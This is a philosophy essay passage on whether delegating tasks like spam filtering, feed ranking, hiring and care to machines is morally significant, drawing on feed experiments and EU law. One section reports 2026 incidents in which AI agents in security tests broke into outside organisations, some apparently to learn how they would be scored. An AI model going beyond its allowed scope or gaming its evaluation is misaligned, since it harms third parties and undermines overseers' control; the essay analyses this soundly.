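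A single figure for *L* also does not show who bears the errors. Fifty blocked messages count the same whether fifty people each lose one or one small charity loses all fifty. There is reason to expect some unevenness. The filters of 2000 could learn from words partly because spam tends to be about subjects that rarely come up in genuine mail. A sexual health clinic or a debt adviser writes about such subjects for honest reasons, so such a filter would tend to give its messages higher spam scores. The legitimate mail in the test collection all came from a mailing list for linguists, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues admit covers a narrower range of topics than most people's email. They measured the filter's total errors, but not how those errors were distributed among senders. Modern filters use much more than words, and whether they burden some honest senders more than others would have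 to be measured.

### Spam blocking as an automatic ethical decision

Mike Loukides, in the O'Reilly essay *Automating ethics*, treats blocking spam as deciding what other people can say and to whom. Programs make these decisions because there are far too many messages for people to do it. A company can't avoid taking an ethical stance by claiming that its system only follows the data, because considering nothing else is also an ethical stance. Loukides holds people responsible for whatever their machines decide, and does not think that making these decisions turns a program into a moral agent.

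His description of what a filter does is too strong. A filter keeps people's words out of an inbox whose owner may not want them, but it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Still, he needs only the weaker point that honest senders have an interest in reaching the people they write to, and the filter affects that interest every time it blocks one of their messages.

Loukides admires spam filtering and thinks Gmail makes its ethical decisions responsibly. It works in the background, since asking the user about every message would defeat the purpose, but it passes doubtful messages to her, sometimes with a warning. It keeps blocked mail for 30 days, during which she can retrieve a message and correct the filter. He contrasts this with card companies' fraud detection software. One company repeatedly rejected his card at a restaurant he often visited, and could neither put the transactions through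 nor prevent further rejections. He credits Anna Lauren Hoffmann with the idea that having a way to correct bad decisions matters more than getting every decision right.

This is awkward for claim 2, whose defender treats reversibility as a feature of the task. Errors in spam filtering are reversible because somebody built a spam folder. A filter that deleted what it blocked would do the same task, but its errors would be permanent. The designers may have chosen the folder mainly to keep customers, but it also protects users and senders from losing messages that matter to them, which is a moral reason for choosing it.

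The protection is also unequal, because only the recipient can open her spam folder. The sender usually doesn't know that his message is there and may take her silence for an answer. If she doesn't look within 30 days, neither of them can undo the mistake.

Loukides is much less happy with recommendation. When Google News started showing him articles about a conspiracy over hamburgers at Cornell University, he could only guess that it was because he had studied there, and he could do little to change it. He also asks whether a song exists if YouTube never selects it for anyone's playlist. He is exaggerating, but a recommender does affect the musicians and sellers it passes over as well as the person who sees its choices. He thinks the ethical problems begin when a company puts its profit ahead of its users' interests, as when a shop steers customers towards its own products.

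### Disagreement about what a feed should do

Users of a spam filter roughly agree on what they want from it, even if they would set the threshold differently. But people disagree about the goal of a recommendation system. A social media feed must select a few posts from many, and "the best ones" could mean those a user will respond to, those she says she wants, or those that do the least damage to relations between people.

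Most platforms rank mainly by engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, which economists call revealed preference. The alternative is to use stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

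In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether users want to see the tweets they engage with. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. They rated each tweet's political slant and the emotions it expressed and aroused, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

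The researchers report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets that the algorithm chose

- expressed more anger (0.47 SD),
- were more partisan (0.24 SD),
- expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and
- left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD).

Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political choices less (0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The algorithm was therefore efficient if the goal is time on the site, but a plain list of recent tweets did better at showing people the political tweets they say they want.

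One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacking the reader's own. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as before. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore show them less of what their opponents say. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became less hostile without becoming more one-sided, but they had added a goal of their own.

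The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. With a larger pool, users might have picked civil posts from the other side. That could reduce the conflict between stated preferences and political variety, but it would not show that either is the right goal.

A platform that has chosen engagement as its goal still has to decide how much each kind of response counts, much as the owner of a spam filter has to set *L* and *S*. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X (formerly Twitter) gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in the posts that X's algorithm promoted.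 Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched less well (−0.15).

The weight given to replies may help explain this. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things they want to argue with, and this was especially true of Democrats. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as strong evidence of interest will show the user more of whatever provoked it. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test. They also ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual user, a question that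 can't be answered by measuring the algorithm's efficiency.

Northwestern University (2026) also describes a feed built around a different goal, which is to reduce the influence of extreme users. It moves the most prolific posters down and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. The team found that diversifying feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. If that holds elsewhere, platforms may have to give up less than they fear, but someone must still decide what counts as toxic or constructive.

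### Effects on people who never see the feed

A feed can change how its users regard other people. This matters because the harms discussed so far fall mostly on the user herself, and a defender of claim 2 could say that she is free to close the app. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feeds have this effect on users' views of others, in a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation.

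A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the team counted a post as polarising if it contained at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed polarising posts far down one group's feeds and added extra ones to another's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100, before and after.

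In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), people who saw fewer polarising posts gave these ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more gave ratings 2.48 points colder (−4.79 to −0.17). The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the usual change in American attitudes.

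The effects are small, and the intervals allow for much smaller ones. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues, who studied Facebook and Instagram for up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation. It is also unclear whether a 2-point change on a survey would affect how anyone behaves towards a neighbour. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that the order of posts can change how users feel about other people, including people who have never used X and so never agreed to anything.

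The most damaging result for claim 2 is that, in the earlier version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between treatment and control groups in time spent on X, likes or reposts. A larger study might find one, though they expect it would be small. If the feeds are about equal on these measures, a platform that judges them only by engagement has no reason to prefer either. It could choose the less polarising feed and lose almost no engagement, and its reason would be the effect on other people.

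Even the experimenters had to weigh one value against another, because they wanted to reduce hostility without silencing people. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, told Northeastern University that they moved posts instead of removing them because of possible concerns about censorship.

The experiment also weakens the argument from consent, because 74.2% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. People who can't tell that someone has rearranged their feed are in a poor position to agree to it. On some platforms they also have little power to change it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, studied TikTok because its main feed comes almost entirely from the recommendation algorithm. In 323 experiments with automated accounts, they found that accounts trained on Republican and Democratic content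 received systematically different partisan material.

A defender might reply that all this concerns the company's choice of goal, and that once the company has chosen one, handing the ranking to a machine raises only the question of how well the machine pursues it. But companies take these two steps together, because a ranking algorithm can't run without a goal, and whoever installs the algorithm also installs its weights. A company could set those weights after long moral debate and then ask its engineers for the fastest program that applies them. That request would be about efficiency, but the decision to delegate the ranking also includes the debate.

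### Which features survive

The five features fare differently in the two tasks:

| Feature | Spam filtering | Ranking a social media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Mostly survives, though people disagree about how to trade one error for the other | Fails: engagement, stated preferences and less hostility call for different feeds |
| Measurable success | Survives once someone has set the costs | Survives only after someone has chosen the goal |
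| Small, reversible errors | Survives for the recipient if there is a spam folder, less so for the sender | Uncertain: the measured effects are small, but nobody knows how long they last |
| Consent, with the user bearing the cost | Half survives: the recipient agrees, but honest senders also bear errors | Mostly fails: users have little knowledge or control, and other people bear some of the cost |
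| No competing values | Fails when the threshold trades the recipient's time against the sender's | Fails |

Claim 2 is therefore false as a general statement about spam filtering and recommendation. It holds for a program that sorts someone's own photographs or picks the next song from records she already owns, because only she is affected by its mistakes. A private spam filter that only flags messages is nearly such a case, since the sender loses little if the recipient still sees his message in her inbox. If the same filter deletes mail at a benefits office, the person who switches it on is deciding how many genuine claims the office will lose to save its staff from reading junk.

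## The view that the difference is one of degree

Bendel (2017) designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds in *LADYBIRD*, and Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG* lists it among nine of his inventions that have gone beyond the design stage. The robot checks whether something is in front of it, whether that thing is an animal and, if so, how big it is. A cat causes no difficulty because it is too large to suck up, but if the robot detects an animal as small as a ladybird, it stops and, if necessary, alerts its owner. Because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, Bendel proposes combining colour sensors with pattern and image recognition.

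Bendel annotates each branch of the robot's decision tree with the reasons for it. Some are moral, and others concern cost or safe operation. He also points out that a vacuum cleaner that can recognise what it is about to suck up would be useful when somebody drops money or jewellery. The robot would stop for a ring to save its owner a loss and for a ladybird because many people think it wrong to kill one, and the two stops would look the same to anyone watching.

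Bendel mentions larger machines that work on the same principle. Prototype mowers spare fawns, prototype wind turbines stop for flocks of birds, and cars could slow down for hedgehogs and toads when the traffic allows. A car that brakes for a toad has to take account of the driver behind. If the toad is replaced with a dog and then with a child, everybody takes the task seriously, but no single step seems to turn an ordinary chore into a moral task.

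Supporters of the view that the difference is one of degree reject claim 2 because they think spam filtering and emergency triage raise the same sort of question with different amounts at stake. They can accept claim 1, but they would add that delegating a moral decision can matter morally very little or a great deal.

### Five ways in which tasks vary

A scale needs something to measure. Five features do most of the work in the cases discussed so far:

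- **Severity:** how much harm a bad error would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether somebody is likely to notice the error and be able to undo it.
- **Effect on third parties:** how much of the harm would fall on people who did not choose the machine.
- **Conflict of values:** how far the task involves trading one thing that matters, such as health, against another, such as privacy.
- **Discretion:** how much the machine settles for itself, as opposed to carrying out instructions that already settle the matter.

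The table scores four tasks from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). It uses irreversibility instead of reversibility, so a higher number always means that more moral care is needed. The scores are rough judgements, and another person might change many of them by a point.

| Task | Severity | Irreversibility | Third parties | Conflict of values | Discretion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private spam filter with a spam folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
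| Program that rejects job applicants before anyone reads their CVs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Care robot that an elderly woman has agreed to have | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Self-driving car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

The hiring program gets a 3 for third parties because the employer chose it and the applicants bear most of its errors. An applicant may never find out that the program misread her CV, or may find out only after someone else has the job. The care robot could let its owner die by ringing for help too late, but most of its mistakes are needless reminders that do no lasting harm. It scores highest on conflict and discretion because it weighs her health against her privacy every day and may reach a different answer each time. A self-driving car can kill people who never agreed to share the road with it, but traffic law settles much of what it should do, and on most journeys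 only safety and speed conflict.

Some of this ranking stays the same however one weighs the five features. The spam filter never scores higher than another task in any column, so it comes last under every weighting. The car scores at least as high as the hiring program in every column, so it never ranks below that program. The care robot's position depends on the weights. If third-party effects count double, the hiring program overtakes it by 14 to 13. If conflict and discretion count double instead, the robot comes first with 18 and the car second with 17. The scores don't determine whether the woman's consent matters more than the robot's freedom of action, so anyone who ranks all four tasks must make that moral judgment.

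Adding up the scores also gives one plainly wrong result. The novelist whose program tidies her old drafts might score 2 for severity, 3 for irreversibility, 2 for discretion and 0 for the rest. Her total of 7 is higher than the spam filter's 5, but her decision is not a moral one, because it can't leave anyone else worse off. The other features seem to count morally only if the decision can affect third parties.

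There is a real difference between affecting nobody else and affecting somebody a little, and admitting this concedes something to people who believe in a sharp line. Those who think the difference is one of degree can reply that very few of the tasks companies sell machines to do affect nobody else at all.

Czyszczoń proposes a different set of measures for regulators, an index that grades AI systems by their complexity, autonomy and predictability. Autonomy is close to discretion, but the other two describe the machine and leave out what happens to people. The Go program AlphaGo is complex, autonomous and hard to predict, but its wrong moves harm nobody. A simple rule that stops a family's benefits when one form is late has none of those properties, yet it can leave the family without food. The index is suited to finding systems whose mistakes will be hard to trace to a responsible person,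 which is why Czyszczoń built it, but it is a poor guide to which tasks are morally serious.

### What the AI Act grades

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to grade tasks by law. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and, from December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The second covers high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. At the third level, which includes chatbots and image generators, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine or its products. The Act introduces no rules for the lowest level, which covers the vast majority of AI systems now in use. The Commission gives video games and spam filters as examples, as it did in *AI Act enters into force* (2024), published the day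 the law took effect.

*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines risk as the probability of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights combined with the severity of that harm. Putting spam filters in the lowest category therefore means that such harm is too unlikely or too slight to justify special rules. It doesn't follow that efficiency is the only thing to consider when choosing a filter. No law forbids breaking a promise to a friend, but whether to keep it is still more than a matter of convenience.

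Discretion also plays a part through an exemption. Under the rule as adopted in 2024, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system used in a listed area such as hiring is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on the decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving finished human work, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. A program that copies the contents of scanned CVs into a table might qualify, but one that profiles applicants by using their data to evaluate what they are like never does.

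The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidance as a warning to employers that adding a person to the process is not enough to escape the high-risk class. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the program does a procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that somebody has already finished. If the program ranks the candidates, a manager's approval of the ranking does not change the program's role.

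The Act treats the four tasks in the table differently. The spam filter is at the lowest risk level and the hiring program is high-risk. The Council of the EU gives transport as an example of a high-risk use, although separate vehicle safety law mostly governs the approval of cars. The care robot may fall at almost any level. Reminding one woman to take her tablets is not obviously among the listed uses. The robot would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needed an outside body's approval, but it might not be if it were sold as a household gadget. Its choices between her health and her privacy would be the same either way. The Act grades such machines partly by the kind of product they are, which is easier to check than how often they have to weigh one value against another.

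Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They include assessing risks, using good-quality data, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for systems covered by product safety law. The AI Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The dates reflect what companies and regulators can manage rather than how serious the task is, since an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects in 2026 loses as much as one it wrongly rejects in 2028.

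### Laws on recommendation and automated decisions

The risk grade given to recommendation systems can depend heavily on what a law is meant to measure. The Bundesnetzagentur lists both personalised product suggestions and spam filters as uses that present no particular risk. ABC News' *The European Union's world-first artificial intelligence rules are officially taking effect* put content recommendation in the same low-risk group in 2024. But another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, places several duties on platforms that recommend content.

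Under Article 27 of that law, all but the smallest online platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including effects on elections, public debate and children.

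The duty to explain and to offer an alternative concerns consent, since people can't agree to a ranking they know nothing about. The duty to assess systemic risks concerns third parties and, through the 45 million threshold, the number of people affected. A feed that makes each reader slightly more hostile to the other political side, as the experiments on X suggest a feed can, does little harm to any one person but might do a good deal across a large part of the electorate. The five features in the table don't include the number of people a machine affects, so using them to compare a national platform with a single household's robot would require adding a sixth.

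Two other laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a human takes part in it. Article 22 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based only on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if another law authorises them with suitable safeguards. When the basis is a contract or consent, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

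The GDPR therefore combines a test of severity with a test of who decides. A spam filter on a private inbox would normally fail the severity test, and a manager who rejects an applicant after reading her CV falls outside the rule because a person made the decision. The difficult cases lie between full automation and a real human decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidance revised in 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under both positions, advice that nobody really questions counts as a decision made by the machine.

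California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower. Like Article 22, it applies when a decision has a serious consequence, here the loss of someone's livelihood, and no human makes it. Any such rule has to specify how much a human must contribute. A manager who signs forty dismissal letters in an afternoon because the names are on a computer's list has arguably not made a decision about each person.

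These laws differ on whether it matters that a person decides. Suppose two companies use the same program to rank applicants. At one, the program sends out the rejections, while at the other, a recruiter reads each file, considers the ranking and decides for herself. The AI Act puts the program in the high-risk class at both companies, because ranking people for jobs can harm them either way. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the first company and probably not to the second. The GDPR is closer to Susienka's view that people facing a life-altering decision are owed somebody's judgement, while the AI Act's classification is closer to the view that what matters is how likely people are to be harmed.

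None of these laws makes its rules depend on whether the machine understands what it is doing. The AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to work with some autonomy and to infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model used to sort CVs would be classified the same way whether it could explain why discrimination is wrong or was replaced by a program that only counted keywords and learned how to weight them. This counts modestly against claim 3, because legislators sorted tasks by their moral seriousness without considering understanding. They may have had practical reasons for leaving it out, since nobody knows how to test for it.

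### When an ordinary task leads to a moral choice

All these ways of grading tasks rely on knowing beforehand what the machine will do. That is reasonable for a spam filter, which can only block messages or let them through, but much less so for a general-purpose agent, which carries out instructions given in ordinary language by using websites, email and other software.

Suppose the manager of a care service tells such an agent to cut the office phone bill. The task looks ordinary and would score 0 or 1 in most columns of the table. The agent finds twelve lines that nobody has used for a month and cancels them. One of them connects an elderly client's fall alarm to the emergency desk, and it went unused because she hadn't fallen. A human clerk might have asked what that line was for. When the manager gave the instruction, nobody, including whoever classified the software, thought it involved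 a decision about anyone's safety.

How the AI Act treats such systems depends on their "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for many kinds of contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

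Under the draft, a company that takes a general-purpose system outside the high-risk class and starts using it to choose between job applicants may also take on a provider's obligations. Freshfields reports that when an agent works through a series of connected actions, a part could stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, has a purely procedural or preparatory function, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts a final version, and the Court of Justice has the final say on the Act.

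These rules would cover the manager who asks a chatbot to rank applicants, since anyone could foresee that use. They would do little about the phone bill case, because no provider lists "cancelling a fall alarm" among the purposes of an office assistant, and none could list everything of that kind. Czyszczoń notices a related problem, that one system may move between the Act's tiers as its architecture changes. The phone bill case is harder because the system and its official purpose both stay the same.

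Events in 2026 showed that agents can affect outsiders in ways nobody asked for. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

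Both cases come from security testing, where people can foresee that a machine might attack the wrong target, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do serious harm. But they show that an assignment may give a poor idea of whose interests are at stake. The assignment was to complete a test, which is supposed to affect only the company running it. The agents in the first case went outside that company to do better on the test.

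This is a difficulty for both sides, but it is worse for anyone who wants to sort tasks into moral and ordinary by name, because "Cut the phone bill" would be classed as ordinary and stay that way. A supporter of the scale can grade the agent by what it is able to do instead of what it has been told to do. Given the same instruction, an agent that can cancel unused lines has much more discretion than one that can only draft a list of them. The manager can act on this difference by letting the agent propose cancellations and keeping the power to approve them.

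Grading by ability has its own drawback. An agent with access to email could in principle ruin a stranger's reputation, so a cautious manager who graded every agent by the worst thing it could do would put nearly all of them at the top of the scale. Weighting each harm by its probability, as the AI Act's idea of risk requires, would bring most of them down again, but nobody has good figures for how often an agent will do something unforeseen. The manager has to decide how much uncertainty to impose on her clients in return for a smaller phone bill. Her choice was already a minor moral one before the agent cancelled anything, and it would have been minor even if the agent had later done great harm that she had no reason to expect.

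### What a defender of a sharp line can say

The argument from small steps is less powerful than it looks. It resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand:

1. Choosing a vacuum cleaner that picks up dust is not a moral decision.
2. If choosing a machine for one task is not a moral decision, neither is choosing one for a task that is only very slightly more serious.
3. Therefore, after enough steps, choosing a car that decides when to brake for children is not a moral decision.

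The conclusion is absurd, so the argument must contain a mistake, probably in the second premise. The same reasoning in the other direction would prove that choosing a program to sort one's own holiday photographs is a grave moral matter. Noon is day and midnight is night, even though nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night. Likewise, a defender of the sharp line can accept any number of borderline tasks and maintain that spam filtering and triage are on opposite sides.

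She also has a good reply to the vacuum cleaner example. The ladybird seems like a borderline case because people disagree about whether insects have interests that count. If they do, a robot that kills one has affected another creature's interests, and whoever bought it has made a small moral decision. If they don't, killing it is like picking up a crumb, unless somebody else minds. Either way, the decision isn't half moral. Bendel leaves the question about insects open. He notes that some people use the vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, and he would let customers have the machine adapted, because he thinks the owner's own morality is often what counts in a house or garden. This is easy to accept for spiders, but it would be shocking to let the owner's morality decide how a machine treats visitors.

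Even where the facts vary by degree, a rule may need a cutoff. Driving gets gradually more dangerous as speed increases, but drivers and police need a specific limit. A company designing hiring software needs to know before it starts whether it will have to keep logs and arrange human oversight, rather than wait for a court to weigh five or six features after something has gone wrong. This is again Sunstein's trade-off between rules and standards. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is closer to a rule. It is relatively easy to apply but can miss a care robot. The GDPR's phrase about decisions that affect someone in a "similarly significant" way is a standard. It can reach cases that no legislator thought of, but people have to argue about what it covers.

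So the defender can keep a line, but she cannot use it to support claim 2. A driver doing 49 kilometres an hour past a school still has to think about safety, even if the limit is 50. A platform with 44 million users in the EU escapes some of the Digital Services Act's duties, but its feed affects much the same interests as that of a rival with 46 million. Someone also has to decide where the line goes. If it is too low, small firms must produce paperwork for harmless software, and if it is too high, some people suffer harm that oversight would have prevented. Legislators who choose between those errors face the same kind of choice as the owner of a spam filter setting her threshold, except that almost all the people affected by the errors are strangers to them.

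The line between tasks that affect only the delegator and tasks that affect other people would exist even if no law mentioned it. But it is in the wrong place to support claim 2, because most spam filters, recommender systems, hiring programs and cars are on the same side of it. The tasks these systems perform differ greatly, but the differences are of degree.

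## If machines have only weak artificial morality

According to Claim 3, the contrast between moral and ordinary tasks depends on whether the machine has strong or weak artificial morality. A machine with only the weak kind behaves acceptably without being a moral agent. Some philosophers would say that such a machine never takes over a moral decision. When a care robot rings the daughter after two refusals, the people who designed it and the people who switched it on have already decided that it should.

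If this is right, claim 1 is still true, but for a more direct reason. When the daughter buys the robot, she is making the moral decisions about her mother's refusals for every future evening, jointly with the manufacturer, rather than choosing who will make them.

### Machines tethered to people

Johnson and Miller (2008) write in *Un-making artificial moral agents* that computer systems are "tethered to humans". They were replying to Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who had argued that sufficiently autonomous and intelligent software can count as a moral agent. A program may run for months without anybody touching it, but people designed it for their own purposes and keep it running.

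A speed bump slows cars down, as a pothole does, but somebody put the bump there for that purpose. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) examines an account by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, who call the bump a moral agent because it enforces a moral rule. They still hold humans, chiefly its designers, responsible for what it does. Brey thinks the word "agent" hides important differences between people and things. He prefers to call such devices "moral factors", because they affect how people behave and who gets hurt, but nobody expects them to deliberate or blames them for failing to.

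Some people who build ethical machines agree that the morality comes from the designers. Alan Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, imagines stopping a child who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole in the pavement. He thinks the intention behind the act makes it ethical. A robot that stopped her would have no intentions of its own but would carry out its designers' intentions. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson want designers and builders to take the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour, and they think it is good that their machines lack the qualities that would make them blameworthy.

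Fossa (2020) seems to disagree. In *Etica funzionale*, he argues that anyone who automates a whole task also hands over its moral side, even when the task is recommending videos. Somebody choosing videos for friends, especially for children, might leave out the offensive ones, so giving the job to an algorithm also means giving up that judgement. He doesn't think the algorithm acquires any judgement, but it requires a functional substitute that produces roughly what a person would have produced in the same circumstances. He warns that similar results don't prove the machine and the person are doing the same thing.

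The two positions are compatible, as another of Fossa's examples shows. A woman who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating and let herself die, and her robot carer keeps feeding her without injuring her. The moral role has passed to the robot in the sense that her treatment depends on what it does. But the robot has not considered her wishes and rejected them. Either its makers decided that it should feed people who refuse, or they never thought about it. "Decided in advance" describes the first possibility well, but it describes the second only in the sense that the makers chose to sell a machine that feeds people and gave it no way to stop.

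### A policy for many cases

A human carer who faced this refusal would decide for one woman, but the robot's makers decide for everyone who owns one. Suppose 5,000 people own the same model, and ten of them will at some point refuse food for good. Six have thought it over carefully, and four are depressed or confused and would later be glad that somebody had persisted. If the makers program the robot to keep feeding, it overrides six considered refusals, and if they program it to stop when told, it lets four people starve who didn't really want to die. A nurse could try to find out which kind of patient she had, but makers who can't build a robot that tells them apart have to decide which group to protect.

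Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, notes further differences between setting such a policy and deciding a single case. Designers have time to reflect, and they have to be explicit. A driver who swerves the wrong way can say that she had only a second to think, but an engineer who specifies when a car should swerve doesn't have that excuse, because she may have had months. Governments can also regulate a policy more easily. Drivers in an emergency often can't follow official guidance, and they would resent the state managing their every move, but a regulator can tell a manufacturer what its software must do.

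### Whose proxy is the machine?

The daughter decides for one household and the manufacturer for thousands, so they may want different things from the same robot. Whether the robot should act for her or for the manufacturer is an example of what Thoma calls the Moral Proxy Problem. "Low-level agents" are the people who would have faced the individual case without a machine, such as drivers or nurses, and the users who now own one. "High-level agents", such as designers, distributors and regulators, can control many machines at once. The choice between them affects who is responsible for the machine's behaviour. It also affects design, because a low-level agent considers what the machine should do in one situation, while a high-level agent considers what will happen if every machine of that type does the same.

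There are two main arguments for the low-level answer. The first is that if users have to answer for what their machines do, it seems unfair to give them machines whose choices make sense only from the manufacturer's position. The second is that reasonable people disagree about moral trade-offs, so it may be best to let each owner adjust the machine's ethics settings. People who favour adjustable settings often call compulsory ones paternalistic. Thoma replies that the charge assumes that the choice belongs to the owner, since overruling someone's choice is paternalistic only if it was theirs to make.

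The two perspectives often lead to the same design. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whom Thoma cites, point out that each owner might set her car to protect herself first, even though all the owners would prefer every car to be set with others' safety in mind. Each owner therefore has her own reason to accept a compulsory setting. Thoma's main contribution is to show that the two perspectives diverge when the machine has to take risks.

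### One rescue and a thousand rescues

In Thoma's example, a computerised rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. Going to Accident 1 saves one person for certain. Going to Accident 2 has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Accident 2 has the higher expected number of lives saved (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), so a risk-neutral machine always chooses it. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 even if they had time to deliberate, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving the three to 34%. The expected number is then 1.02, still slightly more than one, so a risk-neutral machine would still choose Accident 2 over saving one person for certain.

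Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 often does so because the first £100 would do her more good than the next £200. That can't explain the rescuer's caution if every life counts equally. The rescuer is averse to risk itself, and accepts saving fewer lives on average to avoid the chance of saving nobody.

Now suppose a designer has to settle the same choice for many rescue centres. Over *n* independent cases, always choosing Accident 2 saves 1.5*n* people on average, with a standard deviation of

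$$3\sqrt{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 1.5\sqrt{n}$$

The average advantage over Accident 1 grows in proportion to *n*, but the spread grows only with the square root of *n*, so a bad overall result becomes less likely as *n* increases.

| Number of rescues | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Average saved by always choosing Accident 2 | Standard deviation | Chance that Accident 2 saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
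| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | Practically zero |

Thoma uses 100 cases and says only that the chance of doing worse is below 0.5%. With 1,000 cases, the cautious policy's total is more than ten standard deviations below the other policy's average. A single rescuer may reasonably choose Accident 1, but Thoma thinks no one setting policy for all the centres could reasonably do so.

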